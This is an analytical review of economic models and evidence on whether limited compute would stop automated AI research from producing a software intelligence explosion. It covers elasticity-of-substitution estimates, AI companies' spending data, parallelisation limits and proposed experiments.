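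With α = 0.5, the first 1% of extra labour makes research 0.5% faster. Once labour has grown by a factor of L, another 1% makes research only L^ρ ÷ (1 + L^ρ) percent faster. At ρ = −0.4 and ten times the labour, the gain is 0.28%. At fixed compute, r falls in the same proportion, so a starting value of 1.2 would drop to 0.68. Acceleration stops when r falls to 1, which happens once labour has grown by a factor of (2r − 1)^(−1/ρ), where r is the starting value.

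| ρ | Growth in labour before acceleration stops, if r starts at 1.2 | If r starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4-fold | 3-fold |
| −0.4 | 2.3-fold | 16-fold |
| −0.2 | 5.4-fold | 243-fold |
| −0.1 | 29-fold | 59,000-fold |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

Both starting values are within the range of 0.5 to 2 that Eth and Davidson gave for fixed hardware. At ρ = −0.4, Epoch's claim is correct for any starting r below about 1.8.

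Acceleration can therefore end long before research nears its ceiling. It might not happen at all if replacing human researchers with AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold at once. In that case, with ρ at −0.2 and r starting at 1.2, research would jump to about six times today's speed, but each doubling of efficiency would then take longer than the last, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

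### Whether a factory estimate applies to AI research

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to 0 in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher than short-run ones. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the new workers get in each other's way at first, but over time the factory reorganises to make better use of them. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is why the Cobb–Douglas function, which has a ρ of 0, describes long-run growth well. Reorganising a factory can take years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work within days or weeks.

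The long-run pattern is evidence, but it comes from economies in which capital kept growing, so it shows little about what happens when one input stops growing. Oberfield and Raval's estimate already includes production moving between plants, so it doesn't measure only how one factory adjusts to extra staff. And AI researchers might need experiments to find out which new ways of working are better.

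Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt: infinitely many AIs could do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so labour would replace compute completely. He agrees that this isn't feasible in practice. The AIs run on chips themselves, and doing the arithmetic this way would take far more compute than running the experiment.

His objection to extrapolation is stronger. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. A process with a low ceiling looks almost the same as one with no ceiling over so small a range. Doubling labour raises research speed by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = 0. With a thousand times the labour, the two values give speedups of 5x and 32x.

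Economists can estimate ρ by observing how firms change their mix of inputs when prices change, but only near the ratios that firms use. The CES function assumes that ρ is the same at every ratio, largely because this simplifies the mathematics. Epoch's 0.7 therefore deserves little weight, but that is no reason to expect a higher ceiling, because the true curve could also flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

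### Smarter researchers as against more of them

Manufacturing data can show what happens when a factory hires more workers, but not when its workers become much smarter or think much faster, as AI researchers would in a software explosion. Davidson expects compute to limit gains from smarter or faster researchers less than gains from more researchers. His evidence is AI 2027's survey of eight people about how much the best researchers speed up progress.

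However, Davidson also defines the ceiling as applying to AI researchers "no matter how smart they are or how quickly they think". If a smarter or faster researcher just counts as more labour, more intelligence or speed brings research closer to the ceiling but never above it. Thinking speed does work roughly like this, because experiments take just as long however fast the researchers think.

Intelligence could raise the ceiling itself. Suppose better researchers choose experiments that are q times as informative. The same chips do the work of q times as many, so K rises from 1 to q, and the maximum speed becomes q × α^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4, experiments that are ten times as informative would raise the maximum speed from 6x to 57x. More efficient algorithms would also raise K by reducing the compute each experiment needs, unless progress depends on near-frontier experiments, which grow with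 the largest training runs.

Epoch's argument from complementarity and AI 2027's argument from research taste can therefore both be right. The outcome depends on how large q can become, and the evidence for that is mostly guesses by those eight people.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of economic growth. Efficiency gains let a developer run more automated researchers, while capability gains raise the limit on what automated research can achieve but add no researchers. In the model, capability gains alone cannot keep growth exponential, because ideas get harder to find and a fixed number of researchers eventually can't keep up. Smarter researchers help most when their number also grows, which depends on software becoming more efficient.

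### Routes that need few experiments

In a CES function with a negative ρ, the scarcest input limits how far research can progress. Davidson thinks AI research may instead have several alternative routes to progress. Developers could learn from very small experiments, design much better ones, build more elaborate software around existing models, or use a model's own output to train the next one. Limited compute would have to block all of these routes to prevent an intelligence explosion.

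The logic is good. If some kinds of research need less compute than others, a company with plenty of AI labour and few chips will move its labour to them. A ρ estimated from today's mix of research would then be too low. But Davidson doesn't show that any one of these approaches could get all the way to superintelligence. Generating training data with a model uses a lot of inference compute, and better software around a model may soon run out of easy improvements. His list shows that researchers would have things to try, but not that they could keep accelerating for years' worth of progress.

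### How fast research could possibly go

Davidson bases his range for ρ mainly on the argument that the economic estimates imply implausibly low ceilings on research speed. He had heard that they range from −1.2 to −0.15, which means that unlimited superintelligent labour would make research only about 2 to 100 times faster. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible, which rules out a ρ below −0.3, and one below 30x somewhat implausible, which makes a ρ below −0.2 unlikely.

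These judgements come from thinking about what AI researchers could do with abundant labour, and from talking to some of them about it. For example, they could optimise every part of the software or stop each failing experiment early. Such savings have no close equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but grants that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum speed.

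The lower end of the range is therefore an intuition about the maximum speed, expressed as a value of ρ. Calculating a 32x ceiling from that value is circular and adds no evidence for the intuition.

Greenblatt and Lifland try to make the intuition more systematic in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They compare three imaginary companies that each use 10 million H100-years of compute in total, but over different lengths of time, which represent different speeds of thought.

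| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | similar to today's leading companies | among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If slower and weaker staff reduce progress that much, he argues, faster and better staff should increase it at least as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects much less would have to believe that extra labour stops being useful at about the level that human researchers happen to provide.

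That might be so because companies choose how much to spend on staff and chips, and may already be near a balance between the two. Similarly, a farmer would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual amount of water but gain little from a hundred times the usual amount. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without making either staff or chips useless.

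A harder problem, raised by a commenter, is that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher but uses methods suited to a world with far fewer. A company that had always had that many chips would have automated much of its testing and would lose less from its slow staff. The guessed tenfold loss may therefore partly reflect the shock of a sudden change, and the symmetry argument would carry that error over to AutomatedCorp. Another commenter expected a speedup of 10x rather than 20x, because many research groups working in parallel would keep finding the same things.

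Greenblatt's 20x figure is a guess, though he explains it carefully. He agrees that experiments which vary the amount of labour could show whether he is right, but no one has run them yet.

### Davidson's odds

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative.

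Epoch reports that software improves three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement takes about 8 to 10 years. To fit it into one year, software would have to improve 8 to 10 times as fast as today on average, even as ideas got harder to find. That is impossible if ρ is −0.4, because research could then speed up at most 6x. If ρ is −0.2, a 10x speedup takes about a thousand times today's labour, even if ideas don't get harder to find. Most of the 10–40% must therefore depend on ρ being very close to 0, or on experiments needing less compute or becoming more informative.

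Davidson says that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown more than about a thousandfold. But at a thousandfold, −0.2 gives a speed of 10x and 0 gives 32x, which is a large difference for a forecast in which everything happens within a year.

Davidson says he isn't sure that he and Epoch differ on the overall conclusion, and his range is compatible with Epoch's view that an explosion is unlikely by default. Later work has not removed the objection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) proposes policies for a possible explosion, but still lists limits on compute among the frictions that may slow software progress.

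### Applying the formula to another era

In a comment on the forum version of Davidson's post, Greenblatt objected that the formula gives absurd results if one starts from a different year. Suppose the world had today's chips, but the only person working on AI was Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a normal researcher. With ρ at −0.4, the formula implies that billions of superintelligences would make research only a few times faster than Bob does. But today's companies are already far more than a few times faster than Bob. Because the formula treats researchers and compute symmetrically, it also implies that in a world with today's researchers and a single abacus, modern chips could make research only a few times faster.

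Davidson replied that the calculation only works from a starting point where neither input is already a severe bottleneck, and the algebra supports him. The weight on compute, α, depends on which era's values are set to 1. If Bob provides a ten-thousandth of today's research labour, the same underlying function gives compute a weight of about 0.02 in his world instead of 0.5, and the ceiling is about 10,000 times his speed. The absurd result appears only if α stays at 0.5.

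Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. He estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four, in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012. If α is 0.5 today and ρ is −0.4, compute must have been such an extreme bottleneck in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have made progress only about 1% faster, which is very hard to believe. At ρ = −0.2 the gain would have been 6% to 9%, but that still seems low.

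Davidson found the argument compelling against the simple version of the formula, and he moved further towards a ρ above −0.2 because of it. He thinks it is weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown by nowhere near eight orders of magnitude. This is the only argument for a ρ near 0 that uses the history of AI research, although its labour figures are rough estimates.

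### Models that do not use the CES function

The CES function describes how labour and compute combine at one moment. It leaves out how the improvements they produce make the same labour and chips more productive later. Growth models in the tradition of Charles Jones describe this feedback directly. If A is algorithmic efficiency and the stock of chips is fixed, a simple version is

dA/dt = c × A^m

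The growth rate of A is then c × A^(m−1), so progress accelerates if m is above 1. The exponent m is lower if new ideas get harder to find, and higher if AI researchers become more numerous and capable or if better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments.

Such a model can produce an explosion even when adding labour at any one moment helps only a little, provided that better software makes the chips useful enough. But holding m constant assumes that no hard limit appears as AI labour grows. Putting a CES function inside the model allows for such a limit, and then ρ matters again. Switching to this model also adds a second unknown, how much algorithmic improvements increase what a chip can contribute to research, which nobody has measured well.

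Greenblatt suggested an asymmetric alternative, in which more compute would always speed up research, but more labour would speed it up only up to some maximum multiple that hardly depended on the amount of compute. This would keep a low ceiling without implying that researchers were nearly useless in 2012. Oddly, though, further labour would eventually stop helping even if compute grew just as fast.

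Davidson offered a version of the objection in which some experiments must wait for the results of others, which limits how many useful rounds fit into a day. He modelled this with a logarithm, so that speed rises almost in proportion to research effort at first and then flattens. He doesn't believe this version, because other sciences have never reached a point where more research effort stopped being worthwhile, and because the flattening starts just above today's level only if the constants are chosen carefully.

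*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors and finds that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. But in this model, higher economic output funds more research, and research in other sectors advances too. The model describes how a wider economy might get around a bottleneck, which takes longer than AI 2027 allows. It doesn't show what software could do on a fixed set of chips.

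### Dividing research among many agents

Epoch AI based a separate objection on the point about experiments that have to wait for each other. Its head of economics, Phil Trammell, argues that most models of an explosion overestimate how much a huge number of AI researchers could do at once. Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams doing the same work produce one useful result. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

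His example is a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many join the team, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work in parallel. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers and equipment or the parallelisation technology for using them together.

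In AI research, the limit comes partly from experiments and partly from coordination. Some of the calculations in a training run must be done in sequence. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Coordination is a limit because a million AI researchers each need something useful to do, and they have to learn from each other's results.

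This limit differs from the compute bottleneck because buying more chips does not remove it. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology under study, an explosion happens later.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

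AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything earlier copies knew, and they can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large, perhaps one-time, increase in how many can usefully work together. A hundred copies may still explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would, because they share blind spots, although developers could eventually train them to differ more. Smarter researchers would speed up progress without increasing the number of researchers, so a limit on how many can usefully work together affects AI 2027's argument from research taste less than a forecast based on the number of copies.

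Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he has no estimate of how fast parallelisation technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

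## What four laboratories' spending says about replacing compute with researchers

Erdil and Barnett took their elasticity from American factories because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, made a first attempt at one, using how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips as chips became cheaper. The result depends on how compute is measured. When Whitfill and Wu measure it as raw computing power, they find that it is a strong substitute for researchers, so a fixed stock of chips would hardly slow a software intelligence explosion. When they measure it by the number of large experiments it can support, they find that it is an almost perfect complement to researchers, and a fixed stock would prevent such an explosion.

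### Three conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu describe algorithmic progress with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. F is the CES function, with elasticity of substitution σ and weight α on compute, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, four times the research effort only doubles the speed of progress.

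The exponent φ describes how past improvements affect the next ones. At φ = 1, a constant research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. As efficiency rises, that percentage shrinks if φ is below 1, because ideas get harder to find, and grows if φ is above 1, because they get easier to find. For φ below 1, the returns to research are r = λ/(1 − φ).

Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and only A can change. The number of AI researchers the company's chips can run is proportional to A. These AI researchers soon far outnumber the humans, so L also grows in proportion to A. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on σ.

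- If σ is below 1, the chips set a ceiling on F. Near the ceiling, more labour adds almost nothing, and dA/dt is proportional to A^φ. The percentage growth rate rises only if φ is above 1, so ideas must get easier to find.
- If σ is exactly 1, F equals K^α × L^(1−α), and dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + (1−α)λ). Progress accelerates if that exponent is above 1, which is the same as r(1 − α) being above 1.
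- If σ is above 1, labour can take over from compute entirely. F ends up proportional to L, the exponent becomes φ + λ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI. They therefore consider an explosion plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1.

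These conditions apply to the long run and give the same result for a σ of 0.9 as for a σ of 0.5, although the ceiling is hundreds of times higher at 0.9. A σ just below 1 would stop an explosion only after software had improved enormously.

### How budgets reveal the elasticity

A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will shift money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. With a CES function, this leads to

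ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w their average pay and p the price of compute. Suppose compute halves in price relative to pay. If the company responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1, and it still spends the same share of its budget on compute. If it quadruples compute per employee, σ is 2. If it adds only 41%, σ is 0.5.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years the paper lists for each company add up to 25. The headcounts include staff who do no research. The pay figures come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each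 company probably had at the time.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for published models. They call experiment compute their coarsest variable.

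They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025. Data from later years would add a lot of variation, since companies now spend far more on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But some of those chips now run AI agents that do research, so anyone who extended the data would have to separate compute used as labour from compute used for experiments.

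### Two versions of the estimate

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when raw compute is the input. At that value, if labour and compute start with equal weights, ten times the labour would make research 4.6 times faster on the same chips, and a thousand times the labour would make it about 330 times faster.

This version assumes that an experiment of a given size stays equally useful as final models grow. If companies need larger experiments to find out what works in larger models, the same compute pays for fewer useful experiments each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments,

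E = x × K/T

where T is training compute. A company with as much experiment compute as training compute can run one experiment at full size. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and it can run a thousand. The equation to estimate becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the margin of error easily includes 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows too.

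The table lists the main estimates and the checks, with standard errors in brackets. The standard errors account for uncertainty in the data in every row except the last.

| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
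| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Both main results come from the companies spending a growing share of their money on compute. Compute got cheaper over the period, and a buyer who spends a growing share of the budget on something as its price falls is replacing other things with it, so compute looks like a substitute for staff. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. When the share spent on something rises along with its price, the buyer can't easily do without it, so experiments look like a complement to staff.

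The estimate of 2.58 is probably too high. Between 2014 and 2024, AI companies learned that larger models work better, and investors gave them much more money, so they would have bought more chips per employee even if prices had not changed. The method attributes those extra purchases to cheaper compute. The estimate using only data from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1.

### What the near-frontier estimate measures

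The assumption about experiment compute is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version. If K is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments is always x/3 at every company, so the data can't be used to estimate how companies trade experiments for researchers.

Some algebra shows what the regression measures instead. Write b for the coefficient on ln T, which should equal 1 − σ, and replace K with T/3:

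ln T − ln 3 − ln H = σ × ln(w/p) + b × ln T + constant

Rearranging gives

ln H = −σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − b) × ln T + constant

The estimate of σ no longer depends on experiment compute. It is the response of headcount to relative prices, with the sign reversed, at a given level of training compute. Suppose a company had the same training compute in each of two years, but pay relative to the price of compute was twice as high in the second. σ is 0 if the company employed the same number of people in both years, and 1 if it employed half as many in the second.

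An estimate of −0.10 therefore means that headcount was about 1% higher when pay was 10% higher relative to compute. That is unsurprising in a boom, when companies hire more people and pay them more. A boom would push the estimate down whatever the true elasticity was. Whitfill and Wu try to remove this kind of bias by using general wage levels where each company is based, but these only weakly predict relative prices once the regression includes training compute.

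The model also gives a second way to estimate σ from the same regression. Because b should equal 1 − σ, headcount should rise with training compute at a rate of σ. If σ were 0, each company's headcount would have stayed constant, along with its number of experiments. But OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after ChatGPT's release, according to figures used in Ho and Whitfill's essay for Epoch AI.

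To illustrate what such growth could imply with invented numbers, suppose training compute grows a thousandfold while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. A near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to an employee. If the company now has ten times as many employees per experiment, σ is ln 10 ÷ ln 100, or 0.5. Researchers and experiments would still be complements, but far from perfect ones. The paper's tables do not list b, so they don't show how much its two implied values of σ differ.

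Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute changed. An error in the ratio doesn't affect the estimate if it is the same factor every year, because the regression uses only changes. To raise the estimate to 1, the true ratio would have had to more than double each time the price of compute halved relative to researchers' pay. There is little evidence on how the ratio moved. Davidson has the impression that it fell, which would tend to push the corrected estimate further below zero, where the model makes no sense.

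The paper gives one reason to distrust the raw-compute version. If that version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. This test is weak here because training compute also determines the assumed experiment compute, so any error in it appears on both sides of the equation and distorts the result.

The data thus support neither 2.58 nor −0.10 as a measurement. They do show how much depends on whether research needs near-frontier experiments.

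### Whether research needs near-frontier experiments

Large experiments matter if methods that work in small models fail in large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but says researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases and might get better at it. It calls the evidence mixed. The five researchers from leading AI companies interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with 900 times as much research labour.

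Davidson, in his Forethought article on compute bottlenecks, disputes the near-frontier argument. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it has not.

A commenter on the forum copy replied that the number of experiments may have held steady within each company, even if the industry as a whole ran fewer and companies shared less of what they learned. A developer that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still put half of that into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the full size. Davidson still suspected that training runs had grown faster than the companies' total compute, though he wasn't confident.

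Whitfill and Wu's equation shows what this history implies if σ is 0 and the number of near-frontier experiments limits research. If that number stayed constant, F did too, and steady progress requires a φ of 1. If the number fell, steady progress requires a φ above 1, which is the condition for an explosion when σ is below 1. The strict version of the objection, combined with Davidson's account of the past decade, would therefore imply an explosion.

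One of the assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps the growing number of researchers made up for the lack of experiments, in which case σ is well above 0. Perhaps researchers learned enough from small experiments. Easy improvements may have kept appearing as models grew. Or progress may not have been steady; Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate weak.

Moderate complementarity fits the history better than perfect complementarity. Davidson guesses that research labour has grown perhaps 100-fold in ten years, but only about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0.7, as in manufacturing, then an extra 1% of labour that speeds up research by 0.5% today would have sped it up by 0.72% ten years ago. Under these assumptions the bottleneck has tightened,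 but researchers are still worth hiring.

In a variant of Greenblatt's example of Bob, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its staff are aliens who think ten times slower. If labour and experiments were strong complements, the aliens would have no use for more chips, because they could not keep up with the ones they had. Davidson thinks more chips would still help them, for instance by letting them search many model designs automatically or run every test at full size. He considers this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, though a sceptic could accept that the aliens would not want more chips.

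### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson also replies that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, a point he had already made with Eth. How much this helps depends on how quickly the number of useful experiments grows.

In the extreme case, each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, whatever σ is, so F is proportional to A. This makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ + λ). Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements.

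Better algorithms do not automatically relieve the compute bottleneck if experiments have to be near-frontier. They let an experiment achieve more with the same compute, but they do the same for the final training run, so the experiment is no closer to the frontier than before. In the formula for E, the gain multiplies both K and T and cancels out.

A company could avoid this by pausing work on more capable models for a while and trying only to match its best model's capability with less compute. Each improvement would reduce the compute needed for full-size experiments and let the company run more copies of its AI researchers. Later it could use those copies to develop a smarter model. But nobody knows whether methods found this way would work as well in more capable models.

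AI 2027 holds the compute for training runs constant, but its AI systems become more capable at every milestone. If a useful experiment needs a fixed fraction of the final run's compute, the number of experiments can grow only if more chips go to them. If a useful experiment only needs to reach a fixed level of capability, the number also grows as algorithms improve.

In intermediate cases, the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to A^s, where s is between 0 and 1. At s = 0.5, doubling efficiency allows 41% more experiments. With σ below 1, the input that grows more slowly limits progress, so F becomes proportional to A^s, and progress accelerates if r × s is above 1. If r is 1.2, this requires s to be above 0.83. The value of s could also be below 1 because experiments mostly train models while AI researchers mostly run on finished ones, and efficiency in training and in running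 models may improve at different rates.

Counting better algorithms as cheaper compute also changes the estimate of σ. The table's adjusted-price row does this by assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months, and in the raw-compute version σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves σ below 1, which makes compute and researchers complements instead of substitutes.

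However, the adjustment appears to be incomplete. Better algorithms make each chip do more work, which lowers the price of a unit of work and raises the number of units per employee, but the adjustment changes only the price. A rough correction treats all the figures as smooth trends and measures growth as a multiple of the original change in prices. On that scale, compute per employee grew by 2.58, and the efficiency gain must have added about 1.9 to the change in prices for the estimate to fall to 0.89. Adding the same gain to the quantity gives a σ of (2.58 + 1.9) ÷ (1 + 1.9), or about 1.5. Adjusting both price and quantity therefore weakens the case for substitution but doesn't reverse it.

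### The middle case

Ho and Whitfill also consider a σ of exactly 1, where fixed compute slows research without setting a ceiling. Progress then accelerates if r(1 − α) is above 1, so they need values for both r and α.

Ho and Whitfill estimate α, the weight on compute, from OpenAI's budget. If markets are competitive, α equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute's share was 59%. The share rises to about 75% if they count only research staff and include stock paid to employees and a wider range of R&D costs. They use the average, 0.67.

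For r, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs:

r = g_A ÷ (α × g_K + (1 − α) × g_L)

They estimate that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022 (1.3 in natural logarithms) and its staff about 2.3-fold (0.85). They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year (1.1). With these figures, the formula gives an r of 0.96. Their other method measures research input by the number of published papers, and its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9.

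Each method has biases. OpenAI's figures exclude ideas from universities, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher. But chips became cheaper, so OpenAI's compute grew faster than its spending on compute, which would make r lower. Paper counts leave out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now use.

With α at two thirds, fixed compute cuts all these values of r to a third. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.96 becomes 0.3. An explosion would then require r to be above 3 before the cut, and AI 2027's largely guessed value of about 4 would be high enough. Eth and Davidson reduced r by only about half for fixed hardware.

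A value below 1 still allows some fast progress. With r at 1.2, α at two thirds and no duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% longer than the last. If the first takes 30 days, five doublings take 11 months instead of four, and ten take about six years instead of six months.

A σ of exactly 1 is an assumption made for convenience. It implies that companies spend a constant share of their budget on compute whatever it costs, but Whitfill and Wu found that the share had risen. Ho and Whitfill present a σ of 1 as a baseline and describe their α as a snapshot.

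Their cut to a third also assumes that experiments never need less compute. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to A^s, the condition becomes r × (1 − α + αs) > 1. The table shows how high r must be in each case.

| Extra experiments when efficiency doubles | σ below 1 | σ = 1, with α = 2/3 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | no r below infinity is enough | 3 | 1 |
| 41% (s = 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
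| 68% (s = 0.75) | 1.33 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 100% (s = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If better algorithms do not allow more experiments, the answer depends almost entirely on σ, the ease of replacing compute with researchers. But σ does not matter in the long run if better algorithms increase the number of experiments as much as they increase the number of AI researchers. With r between 1.2 and 1.9, the compute needed for a useful experiment is therefore as important as σ, and nobody has measured either well.

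Leaving experiments out of a model can easily change its forecast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds an explosion in 49% of its simulations, but it models only the compute that runs AI researchers. Its central estimate for the returns from better efficiency is 1.07, so if a shortage of experiments lowered those returns by more than about 7%, they would fall below 1.

### Experiments that could settle it

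Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Because the budgets are random, a hiring boom or a change in strategy could not distort the result. Whitfill and Wu plan such randomised trials to measure σ.

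Such a trial would not need a huge workforce, because σ concerns the ratio of labour to compute. Cutting some teams to a hundredth of their usual chips would show what happens when labour is abundant relative to compute. The teams would need enough time to adapt, or the trial would mostly measure the shock of losing their chips. Even then, it could not show what researchers much smarter than people would do with the same budget.

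Another proposal is to take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If small runs reliably identify the best methods for large ones, companies need few near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and controlled experiments could separate the two. They would consider an intelligence explosion less likely if most progress came from data, although AI can improve data too, for example by filtering it or checking answers.

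Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that governments consider requiring the companies to report how they divide R&D spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Yearly figures would replace the one-third assumption. The scaling tests are harder for outsiders to run, because checking whether a method works at the frontier takes enough chips for a frontier training run.

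## How much of past AI progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware

To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill assume that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year. Other estimates range from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year, so algorithms may account for between a fifth and almost three quarters of the recent growth in effective compute. Much of the measured progress may also have depended on training runs getting larger, and that part would stop if the number of chips stopped growing.

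### How researchers measure the split

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers collect the release dates, training compute and test results of many models, and work out how much improvement the growth in compute leaves unexplained. A simple version of the method fits the equation

performance = a + b × (ln C + g × t)

where C is training compute, t is the date in years and g is the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The data give the effect of compute on performance (b) and the yearly improvement among models with the same compute (b × g). Dividing the yearly improvement by the effect of compute gives g.

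Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that models with equal compute score 5 points higher each year. A year of algorithmic progress is then worth half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.2 times the compute (10^0.5). A model released a year later therefore needs about a third as much compute for the same score.

A more direct method is to choose one level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, 2026) shows how misleading the result can be with only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about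 244 million.

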